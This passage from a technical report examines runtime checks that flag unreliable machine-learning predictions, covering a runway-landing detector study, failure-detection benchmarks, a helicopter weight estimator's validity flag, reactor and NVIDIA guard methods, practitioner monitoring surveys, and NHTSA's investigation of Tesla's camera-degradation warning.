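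One of their recommendations is to fit the check only to training examples that the model classifies correctly, which takes almost no extra work. Developers usually fit it to all the training data, but misclassified examples often lie far from the rest of their class and so stretch the boxes. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its flags that were correct stayed at about 68%.

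### The landing task and its three checks

Three of the same researchers worked on the landing study by Dario and colleagues, which treats error detection and OOD detection as complementary. During the approach, a camera photographs the ground ahead, and a neural network draws a box around the runway. The system computes the aircraft's position from the runway's position in the image.

The ODD requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings. The aircraft must also be inside an approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away along its track and within 4° of the centre line, with limits on its descent angle, roll, pitch and yaw.

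Dario and colleagues used LARD, a public collection of runway images. Its training set contains 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio, and they kept the 7,868 (64%) that were inside the cone. They split these by runway, because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have made validation too easy. They then trained a small version of the YOLOv5 object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways, including some images from outside the cone.

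They applied three checks in sequence:

| Check | What it examines | When it rejects an image |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions (ODD) | Aircraft position and attitude, from other sensors | Any value is outside the approach cone |
| Unfamiliar data (OOD) | Brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the image | Any value is extreme compared with the training images |
| Model errors (OMS) | The network's internal values for each runway it detects | The values fall outside boxes drawn around those of correct training detections |

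The out-of-distribution check uses only the image. Dario and colleagues classify scores based on a network's representation or outputs, including Mahalanobis distance, as error checks, because an unusual representation may come from an unusual image or from a network error on an ordinary one. Guérin and colleagues had earlier drawn the distinction by how researchers evaluate a check rather than by what data it uses.

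### Results on ordinary images

Dario and colleagues counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area that the two boxes covered. If the network missed the runway or drew an extra box, they counted the whole image as an error. They then measured three shares of all images:

- Safety gain is the share on which the network was wrong and the check rejected the image.
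- Residual hazard is the share on which the network was wrong and the check accepted the image.
- Availability cost is the share on which the network was right and the check rejected the image.

The last column of the table, selective risk, follows from the other three.

| Checks | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
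| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three checks caught 48% of the errors. Their combined safety gain was 9.7%, while their individual gains sum to 12.7%. Dario and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the checks are complementary.

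That evidence is weak, because the checks also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 8.2 percentage points of errors, only slightly fewer than the measured 9.7. Random checks would also look complementary, because they would mostly reject different images. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%, and the ODD and OMS checks achieved about the same rate without the OOD check.

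The OMS check was the most selective of the three. About 38% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 22% for the ODD check and 21% for the OOD check. The lower figure matters less for the ODD check, because the specification doesn't cover images from outside the cone, even when the network gets them right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

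### Results on corrupted images

They also applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three levels of severity. The ODD check can't detect these changes because they leave the aircraft's recorded position and attitude the same. The table gives a selection of results as shares of all images:

| Corruption | Network wrong | Errors caught, OOD | Correct answers withheld, OOD | Errors caught, OMS | Correct answers withheld, OMS |
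|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Heavy defocus blur | 61.6% | 61.6% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 15.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The OOD check caught every error under heavy defocus blur and noise, but only because it rejected every image. In heavy fog it rejected 95% of the images, although the network was right on 71%. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. Fog is also outside the ODD, which is another reason to reject these images. Under medium frosted blur, however, the OOD check missed most of the errors. Its four image properties cover only some of the ways an image can degrade.

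Under heavy noise, the OMS check did worse than random rejection would have. The network was wrong on 82% of all images, but only 36% of the images the check rejected were errors. One possible reason is that the check examines the runways the network detects, so it may have nothing to examine when noise prevents the network from detecting any.

### Predicting missed people

Missed objects are a general problem for checks on object detectors, because an empty result looks the same whether the scene is empty or the detector has failed. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a check called KGFP to predict whether a detector has missed anyone in a photograph.

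KGFP compares the internal features of the detector, YOLOv8, with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels. It works in four steps:

1. Run both networks on the image.
2. Use a small additional network to convert their features into two vectors of 64 numbers.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
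4. Reject the image if the cosine is below a threshold.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained the additional network on photographs labelled by whether YOLOv8 had missed anyone. They set the threshold to reject 5% of the validation images in which YOLOv8 had missed nobody. The table shows the share of people in accepted images whom YOLOv8 detected. "Unfamiliar images" is an average over bad weather and five unusual styles, such as cartoons and tattoos.

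| Check | Ordinary photographs | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| DINO features only, trained on the same labels | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 34.2% |

The OOD scores barely helped separate ordinary photographs with a missed person from those without one. Their AUROC was at most 0.54, compared with 0.93 for KGFP. The scores did better on unfamiliar images, where novelty and failure are more closely related, and the nearest-neighbour score beat KGFP on pictures of handmade objects.

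Much of KGFP's advantage comes from its training labels, which the OOD scores didn't have. The angle adds little, since an ordinary classifier that used the same labels and both sets of features reached 83.7% on ordinary photographs and matched KGFP's 34.2% on unfamiliar ones. Recall among accepted images can also rise because a check rejects crowded scenes, which contain more people to miss.

KGFP gives little protection on unfamiliar images, because YOLOv8 still missed about two-thirds of the people in the unfamiliar images that KGFP accepted. The paper reports 85% recall on both familiar and unfamiliar images in its conclusion, but its results give 34.2% for the unfamiliar ones. Running DINO alongside the detector also adds considerable computation, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet studied the delay this would cause.

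### Benchmarks for failure detection

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared how well scores from OOD detection, selective classification and related fields catch a classifier's errors, which is the stated goal of all these fields. They tested the scores on familiar images, covariate shifts and new classes, and measured the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. Lower values are better.

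The table shows AURC for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 images. For the second row, the model was trained to recognise broad groups of objects, with one class left out of each group.

| Test images | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Left-out classes from known groups | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
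| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis score did better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. Across all six data sets, no published method beat the softmax baseline over the full range of tests. Methods from OOD research did best mainly on new classes that were very unlike the training images.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding had weakened the softmax baseline. A confident network can produce probabilities so close to 1 that 32-bit numbers round them to exactly 1, which leaves many images with tied scores. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of images and lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86 for separating correct predictions from wrong ones. They recommend computing softmax with 64-bit numbers or dividing the logits by a temperature first. Earlier comparisons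 that did neither may have made new methods look better than they were.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues later showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. If a check ranks 100 predictions from most to least confident, an error in first place adds about seven times as much to AURC as an error in 50th place. On CIFAR-10, many of the most confident errors were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so a few bad labels could change how checks rank against each other on AURC.

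Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones. This is the same quantity as residual hazard in the landing study, averaged over all levels of coverage. The error in first place then counts only about twice as much as the one in 50th. AUGRC can also be calculated from the classifier's accuracy, a, and the AUROC for separating its correct and wrong predictions:

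AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

A model with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9 scores 0.009 + 0.005 = 0.014. Perfect ranking would lower this to 0.005, and only better accuracy could reduce it further.

Changing the measure altered the top three of 13 scores on five of the six data sets, so developers shouldn't rely on the exact rankings in the earlier benchmark. Its broader conclusion has held up better. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used both measures and found that simple probability scores detected misclassified images best. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise reports that careful evaluations rarely found that more elaborate scores did better, though it also cites a medical benchmark in which no score was best throughout.

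### Whether correct answers on unfamiliar inputs are luck

Defenders of OOD detection can reply that a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the 60 correct answers count against the OOD detector only because someone checked them afterwards. When the model produced them, no test evidence supported using it on such inputs. The inputs were therefore outside its validity domain, which was a good reason to withhold the answers. Dario and colleagues call rejection on these grounds precautionary, and note that the aviation regulator EASA also sees a need for OOD checks.

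Error checks have a related weakness, because developers fit and test them on particular data too. The OMS check in the landing study caught 20% of the network's errors on ordinary images but only 6% under heavy noise. KGFP's AUROC fell from 0.93 on ordinary photographs to 0.80 on unfamiliar ones. An error check therefore has its own validity domain, and good results on familiar data are not evidence that it will work elsewhere.

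But the argument from luck doesn't apply to the 45 errors on familiar inputs, which an OOD detector is designed to accept. It is also weaker once developers have tested the unfamiliar condition. After Dario and colleagues had measured 71% accuracy in heavy fog, a correct answer there was no longer just luck. That accuracy is far too low for landing an aircraft, but if a retrained network reached the required level on enough foggy images, developers could extend the validity domain to include fog.

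The precautionary argument also requires a check that measures unfamiliarity, and classifier scores often don't measure it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.54 for detecting dogs, because its training had not required it to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Training for detection can also make a model less reliable under covariate shift. In the same paper, outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%. Developers therefore have to decide whether a model should handle foggy images or flag them.

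*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a criterion that would exclude lucky answers. It counts an input as in scope only if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features on which its predictions have been shown to rely. If those features are absent, the system discards the prediction, however high its confidence. "Out of model scope" would then include inputs that the network answers correctly without the right features. Unlike Guérin and colleagues' definition, this criterion can also accept inputs that the network gets wrong, because a network can detect all the right features and still place the runway incorrectly.

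## A helicopter weight estimator that reports its own validity

Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their weight, so operators use a deliberately pessimistic figure that adds up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload. A more accurate figure would improve terrain warnings and help engineers calculate when mechanical parts need replacing. Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA have developed a neural network that estimates the weight during take-off from ordinary flight data. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* describes how they specified the network and tested it on avionics computers.

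In the landing study, the checks determined whether the network's output was accepted. The weight estimator must instead send a validity flag with every weight, which leaves the response to a False flag up to the receiving system.

### Requirements without an expected output

The network receives 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 time steps half a second apart, so each input is 350 numbers covering 12 seconds. The software rescales each parameter to between 0 and 1. An LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward, then produces one estimate of the helicopter's weight from the 350 numbers.

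For conventional avionics software, engineers can specify the correct output for a given input and test whether the program produces it. They can't do this here, because no known formula links the 14 parameters to the weight. The developers can only set limits on the network's errors over many take-offs. One limit applies to the mean absolute error, where yᵢ is the true weight and ŷᵢ the estimate:

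MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

Another applies to R², the share of the variation in weight that the estimates explain. The developers also set slightly looser limits for the 99% confidence intervals of both measures:

| Measure | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, as a share of maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| R² | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| MAE, upper end of the interval | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
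| R², lower end of the interval | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |

For a helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of 4,000 kg, an error of 1.9% is 76 kg, about the weight of one passenger.

To get the intervals, the developers drew 10,000 random samples, with replacement, from the errors on their test data and measured how much the results varied. A separate calculation showed they needed at least 1,811 test samples, and they had 2,110. But the intervals account only for the random variation in which take-offs ended up in the test set. If operators later fly in ways the test set doesn't cover, the average error could be well above 2%.

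The developers also showed that the software's rounding errors stayed within the limit and that no input within the permitted ranges could make the calculation overflow. In eight of nine hardware and compiler configurations, the installed network gave exactly the same outputs as the trained one.

### The rules behind the flag

The estimator's ODD starts as a lower and an upper limit for each of the 14 parameters, which apply at every time step. The developers may then narrow it to exclude regions where the data are too sparse or the network performs badly. The component must output "validity=True" when the inputs are inside the ODD and "validity=False" otherwise. It does this using a set of rules, which can combine parameters. For example, a rule might mark the weight estimate invalid when one parameter is below α and another is above β.

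The paper describes a test for every other requirement on the component but none for this one. It doesn't give the actual rules or values of α and β, the share of take-offs they would flag, or the errors inside and outside the ODD. The flag is therefore only a specification so far, and no published evidence shows that it separates good estimates from bad ones.

As in chemistry, narrowing the domain can raise the reported accuracy. Suppose 5% of take-offs have an average error of 10% and the rest average 1.5%. Excluding the first group lowers the overall average from 1.9% to 1.5% without any change to the network. If the developers used the test data to find the high-error region, they would need new data to measure the error in the narrower ODD fairly.

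Limits on individual values can't detect an unusual sequence. If someone shuffled the 25 time steps of a normal take-off, every value would still be within its range, although no helicopter could fly that way. *Towards Learning Assurance for In-Flight Machine Learning-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Mechouche, Fabre and Valot, 2026) describes a method that could detect this. The method uses functional principal component analysis, which treats each take-off as a set of curves and summarises it in a few numbers that measure how much of each typical curve shape it contains. Engineers can then use simple, explainable methods to define a safe region for these numbers.

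### Building an ODD from data

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) explains how engineers define a component's ODD. They start with the conditions in which the whole aircraft must work, then allocate part of them to each subsystem, component and model. They describe these conditions with three groups of parameters: the environment (such as temperature and wind), the aircraft's operation (such as speed and altitude), and the health of its systems (such as whether a sensor has failed).

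Their example is a component that works during take-off. Its ODD covers altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft and speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4, where Mach 1 is the speed of sound. There are too few data on take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the model inside the component covers only altitudes of 0 ft and above. The table shows how four inputs fare:

| Speed and altitude | Within both component ranges | In the component's ODD | In the model's ODD |
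|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.2 at 5,000 ft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mach 0.2 at −500 ft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mach 0 at 15,000 ft | Yes | No | No |
| Mach 0.45 at 5,000 ft | No | No | No |

The third input is a forbidden combination. Mach 0 is normal for an aircraft waiting on a runway and 15,000 ft is normal for one that is climbing, but no runway is that high. Checking each range separately would accept the input, as the bounding boxes in chemistry accepted unusual combinations of descriptors. A rule that uses both parameters can exclude it, for example:

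altitude ≤ 14,500 + 5,000 × Mach

At Mach 0 this rule allows altitudes up to 14,500 ft, and from Mach 0.1 it allows the full 15,000 ft.

The problem grows with the number of parameters. Fourteen parameters form 91 pairs, and engineers would have to consider a rule for each pair before looking at combinations of three or more. Suppose the parameters formed seven independent pairs and real flights filled half of the rectangle for each pair. They would then fill (1/2)⁷ of the full box, or less than 1%, but the range check would accept the whole box. Methods that learn the shape of the data, such as nearest-neighbour distance, can exclude much of this empty space without hand-written rules.

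The fourth input shows how an ODD can be too narrow. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the ODD may have left out a case that the aircraft will meet in service. Kaakai and colleagues recommend analysing inputs flagged during operation to find such omissions and update the ODD.

Some inputs can pass even a well-drawn boundary. Kaakai and colleagues describe two kinds:

- The ODD may leave out a parameter that matters. Warm air raises the speed of sound, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. A model that receives only Mach number and altitude can't distinguish a hot day from a slower aircraft.
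- A data error can move an input into the ODD. If a scaling mistake turns 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft, the altitude looks normal.

They conclude that monitoring may never detect the first kind, because engineers who could measure the missing parameter would have included it in the ODD. Checking the output may still help if the model returns an impossible value. That check wouldn't work on the weight estimator's final output, because its last layer keeps every estimate between the helicopter's operational empty weight and its maximum take-off weight. For the second kind, they suggest comparing the input with an independent source, such as another altimeter.

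### Human descriptions and the network's actual limits

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid of the University of York raise the more basic objection that the region a network handles well can differ greatly from the ODD its developers wrote down. This is because people describe operating conditions in terms that matter to them, such as roads, weather and markings, while a network processes arrays of numbers. Relying on the written ODD could create false confidence.

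They give the example of an object detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. A painted wall on an ordinary street would be inside almost any written ODD for city driving. They also warn against assuming that fog or rain is hard for a network because it is hard for people.

The landing study supports the objection, because its network failed almost as often inside the approach cone as outside it.

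Ryan and McDermid propose that developers use the written ODD to design the network, then probe the trained network to find where it actually works. They would handle the gaps with safeguards elsewhere in the system, and retrain only if a gap is dangerous and no other measure is more effective. They say they don't know how feasible this is, partly because someone has to translate regions of the network's internal representation into real-world conditions.

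This translation should be easier for the helicopter, since its inputs are physical quantities. If the network overestimates the weight at low speed and high power, engineers can write that down as a rule. Narrowing the ODD where the network performs badly is a step toward what Ryan and McDermid recommend. The estimator stores its trained parameters separately from the program code, so developers can retrain it without changing the software. However, they may then have to revise the validity rules.

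### What aviation guidance asks for

In late 2026, aviation developers work from European guidance and a draft industry standard. EASA's first machine-learning guidance, published in December 2021, covers level 1 applications, which assist a person. Issue 2, from March 2024, adds level 2, in which people and AI work as a team. The draft standard, ED-324, comes from a joint group of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE, which calls it ARP6983. It was open for consultation in 2025, and Kirov's 2026 conference keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, still described it as under development.

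Both documents set high-level objectives that require developers to show that a model performs its intended function and keeps its trained performance on the target system, with evidence that matches the safety risk. The helicopter team assumed Design Assurance Level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. Under ED-324, the team specifies an ODD and requirements for performance, stability and robustness. The component must meet these requirements on data it has never processed.

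Neither document is legally binding, so neither requires a manufacturer to add a validity flag. The helicopter team lists the flag as a derived requirement, an aviation term for one that arises during design rather than directly from a higher-level requirement. Kaakai and colleagues, whose work feeds into the standard, would require that a model never process inputs from outside its ODD. They list monitoring as one of several ways to do this, along with filtering inputs and switching to a backup.

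The draft standard also doesn't yet cover unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. The helicopter system's design includes a separate out-of-distribution detector of this type, which the team leaves to future work. Developers can therefore certify simple rules by established methods, but there is no agreed way to certify a check that could learn from data which combinations are unusual.

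### A guard inside the model

Developers can build a check into the model or run it as a separate program. NVIDIA's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its PhysicsNeMo software, describes both options for models that replace slow physics simulations, such as simulations of car crashes or airflow around a vehicle.

The embedded guard runs during the model's forward pass, the calculation that produces the prediction, and has two parts. One records the lowest and highest value of each number in the model's representation of global settings, such as air speed and density. The other stores representations of the training shapes and measures the mean distance from a new shape to its ten nearest neighbours. By default, the threshold is 1.5 times the 99th percentile of the distances among the training shapes. The extra 50% may help prevent excess flags like those Odor-Sight's threshold raised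 on new molecules.

The guard calibrates itself during training and needs no changes to the programs that train or run the model. But it only prints a warning, and the model still returns its prediction. If another program reads the prediction automatically, the warning may never reach anyone who could act on it. NVIDIA calls the feature experimental, and so far only one of its models includes it.

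NVIDIA also offers a separate check that examines the shape before the model runs. It computes 22 features, including position, size and surface area, and fits a density model to those features in the training data. By default, it warns when the anomaly score is above the 99th percentile and rejects the shape when the score is above the 99.9th. This check works with any model and catches gross mistakes, such as a broken file or the wrong class of vehicle. NVIDIA recommends the embedded guard for subtler changes, because it uses the features the model has learned, and suggests running both where possible. The documentation gives no error rates for either check.

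### LADDR: a separate supervisor

Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, developed a separate "data supervisor" called LADDR at North Carolina State University and Idaho National Laboratory. It gives each prediction a reliability between 0 and 1, which falls exponentially with distance from the nearest training example. Developers choose a radius r for each parameter, at which reliability has dropped to 20%. For one parameter and a distance d, this gives:

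reliability = 0.2^(d/r)

If a training example is at 0.5 and r is 0.18, an input at 0.68 has a reliability of 0.2, and one at 0.55 has a reliability of 0.64. With a reliability cut-off of 0.5, LADDR would accept the input at 0.55 and reject the one at 0.68.

Chen and colleagues tested LADDR on a network that predicts the peak fuel temperature in a nuclear reactor after a coolant pump slows down. Operators can't normally measure this temperature, so they can't directly tell when a prediction is wrong. The data came from simulations. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10 °C. The pump kept at least 51.6% of its speed in the familiar scenarios and dropped to 38.7% or less in the new ones.

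| Scenarios | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 13,825 | 635 | 931 | 4,084 |
| New | 6,865 | 400 | 3,783 | 3,487 |

LADDR reduced the error rate on accepted predictions from 24.2% to 4.4% in the familiar scenarios and from 26.7% to 5.5% in the new ones. But in the new scenarios it accepted only half of the predictions and rejected 35.5% of the correct ones. The network was almost as accurate there as in the familiar scenarios, so many of the predictions LADDR rejected were correct even though the inputs were unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues defend these rejections by arguing that no training data supported the predictions, the same precautionary argument as in the landing study.

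The low error rates probably make the method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues deliberately used a poor network so that LADDR would have plenty of errors to catch. Besides comparing the inputs, LADDR treats the predicted temperature as a third parameter and checks it against the true temperatures of similar training examples. This works well when a network gets familiar cases wrong, but a well-trained network makes few such errors.

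They had also tested LADDR only on data with three parameters. Covering every combination of three parameters at steps of 1% takes a million examples, while covering 14 parameters would take 10²⁸. Real flights occupy only a small part of that space, but a distance check for the helicopter would still need to reduce the number of dimensions, for example with the curve summaries that Mechouche and colleagues use.

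### Choosing between embedded and separate checks

An embedded guard is distributed with the model, so users are less likely to run one without the other. But NVIDIA's software can load a guarded model with the guard switched off. An embedded guard also depends on the model's representation of the input, so it can't react to anything the model has discarded, such as the pacemaker in the heart-size classifier example.

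A separate supervisor can examine the raw input and stay in place when developers replace the model, although they must update its training data and thresholds. It also needs more storage and computation. LADDR needs access to the training examples for as long as it operates, which may be impossible if they are confidential.

Independence between the detector and the model matters most when the fault is in the data processing. The helicopter team plans to put its out-of-distribution detector in the same component as the weight model, which would avoid duplicate code because both need the same rescaled inputs. But if a scaling error turned 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft, both would receive the wrong altitude, and the detector might find nothing unusual. A range check on the original sensor value would catch this error with little extra work.

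### What teams monitor in practice

Outside aviation, few teams seem to check individual inputs in this way. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. The researchers asked the teams to walk through real incidents and recorded what information the teams used.

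In six of the seven sessions, teams tracked summary figures for the predictions, such as the share of positive results. In five, they tracked figures for the inputs, such as how often a value was missing. Teams in only two sessions used rules on individual inputs, such as requiring a user's age to be between 18 and 100. The resulting catalogue contains no score for how unfamiliar a single input is. Seven sessions are too few to estimate how common any practice is, and none involved a safety-critical product like an aircraft.

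Leest and colleagues also cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or only custom-built ones. This suggests that few teams can rely on a standard product. It doesn't show how many models run unmonitored, because the figure combines teams that have no tools with teams that may have built good ones themselves.

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 publications, including 36 blogs, white papers and other non-academic sources. They list out-of-distribution inputs as a major cause of failures in operation. Correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so teams watch for drift in the data instead of measuring accuracy. Naveed and colleagues also found that research often overlooks the difficulties practitioners face, and that automated, customisable tools are scarce.

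### Whether validity checks should be compulsory

The main argument for making these checks compulsory is that an unreliable number looks exactly like a reliable one. The weight estimator's last layer turns any input into a plausible weight, so a terrain-warning system could receive the same "3,200 kg" for a normal take-off or for one unlike anything in the network's training data.

In *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction*, Sanad, Sikal and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in a network that predicts how many instructions a processor will execute per second. Its average error was 0.4%, but the error reached about 24% for some inputs. No threshold on a single input feature separated the bad predictions from the good ones. The researchers therefore grouped the training inputs into clusters and gave each new prediction an error margin based on past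 errors in its cluster.

In one test on programs left out of the training data, 96% of predictions fell within these margins, which averaged 2.87%. A single margin for all inputs had to be 20.28% to contain 99%. However, the method assigns every input to the most probable cluster, even if the input is unlike all of them. In a harder test, the margins contained fewer than half of the predictions for one program.

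Users also can't work out the validity domain themselves. In the example from Kaakai and colleagues, a take-off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which is 11 ft below sea level, is within the aircraft's limits and the component's ODD but outside the model's. A pilot would have no reason to suspect a problem, and only the developers know that the training data stopped at sea level.

A check can prevent much of a model's error while rejecting few inputs if the worst predictions are on unusual inputs. Simões, Casale and colleagues (2024), in *Operational range bounding of spectroscopy models with anomaly detection*, tested this for the European Space Agency's planned Ariel mission, which will study the atmospheres of planets around other stars. They trained a model on one set of simulations and tested it on another with different noise. Rejecting the most unusual 2% of inputs lowered the root-mean-square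 error by about 20%, so these inputs accounted for roughly 37% of the squared error. But they identified this threshold from the test results, so one chosen in advance might do less well.

False alarms are one objection to this kind of check, and LADDR's results show how many there can be when conditions change. Each one would do little harm here, because the helicopter can go back to the pessimistic weight that operators use today, but it would do much more harm in a system with no safe alternative.

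Simple rules add little delay, but some learned checks could be too slow for the helicopter network, which must finish within 1 millisecond. Checking 350 numbers against their upper and lower limits takes 700 comparisons, which even the slower of the two test processors, at 300 MHz, can do in a small fraction of a millisecond. The Turing Institute estimates that a typical check takes 10 to 50 milliseconds, which is 10 to 50 times the network's time limit.

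The extra code also needs its own requirements, tests and maintenance. This work is modest for range rules but much greater for a learned detector that the draft aviation standard doesn't cover. Requiring learned checks now could keep a useful model out of service because nobody could certify its check.

The risk of misplaced trust is harder to dismiss, because users may think "Validity=True" means that the estimated weight is correct, when it means only that the inputs satisfied the rules. The green label in the kidney-toxicity tool carried the same risk. A warning to a driver or pilot also has to come early enough to act on.

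These objections are reasons to limit what the rule demands. Developers could choose the method and the fallback, as long as each prediction comes with a validity signal that the receiving system can read. But requiring only a signal would achieve little, because a component whose valid ranges were as wide as its sensors can measure would comply and almost never set the flag to False. The rule should also require developers to report how often the flag is False and how large the errors are on each side of the boundary. The helicopter team could start with the regions it excludes from the ODD because the network performs badly there, since it must already have measured the errors in them.

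## Tesla's camera-degradation warning: the federal investigation

Another program can respond at once when the helicopter's weight estimator outputs "validity=False", but a warning to a driver works only if the driver notices it in time to act. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether a warning in Tesla's cars meets this condition.

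The warning is part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It then added a "degradation detection system", which is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and alert the driver.

### What the check has to detect

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 24 questions to Tesla, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because the car has wipers and headlights. Some bright light may not count either, because the cameras can correct for it by changing their exposure.

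The letter also suggests that at least part of the check is a trained classifier. NHTSA asks for the training set sizes, thresholds, and counts of correct and incorrect results for two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

Detecting camera degradation means estimating whether an image contains enough information to drive by, which is different from detecting unfamiliar inputs. If Tesla trained FSD on many foggy images, a distance or density score could accept a new foggy image because it resembles the training data, even if the fog hides a car.

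### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, described in its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The agency had received four reports of crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. That car was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

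In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, with a new summary under the same title, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The table compares the two stages when they opened:

| | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
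| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged problem | FSD's controls do not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The degradation check does not detect the problem and warn the driver appropriately |

The larger number is a count of cars equipped with FSD, including the 2025 and 2026 model years, so it doesn't mean that the problem has spread. NHTSA also planned to examine six more incidents that might be related.

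NHTSA first investigated how FSD responds to poor visibility in general, and now concentrates on an alleged problem with the runtime check and its warning.

### What NHTSA has observed and what it alleges

NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect. It writes that the incident data "raise concerns", and its letter to Tesla refers to an "alleged defect". Some news reports went further, including Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which reported that the regulator had "found" that the system fails to warn drivers. Electrek adds that NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, in this case by September 2027, and then either closes the case or seeks a recall.

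In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system missed the problem or did not alert the driver early enough. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

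Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles can't show how often the check works, because a car that warned its driver in time to avoid a crash would not appear in the file. To calculate the check's detection and false-alarm rates, NHTSA would need to know how often cars encountered poor visibility and what the check did each time.

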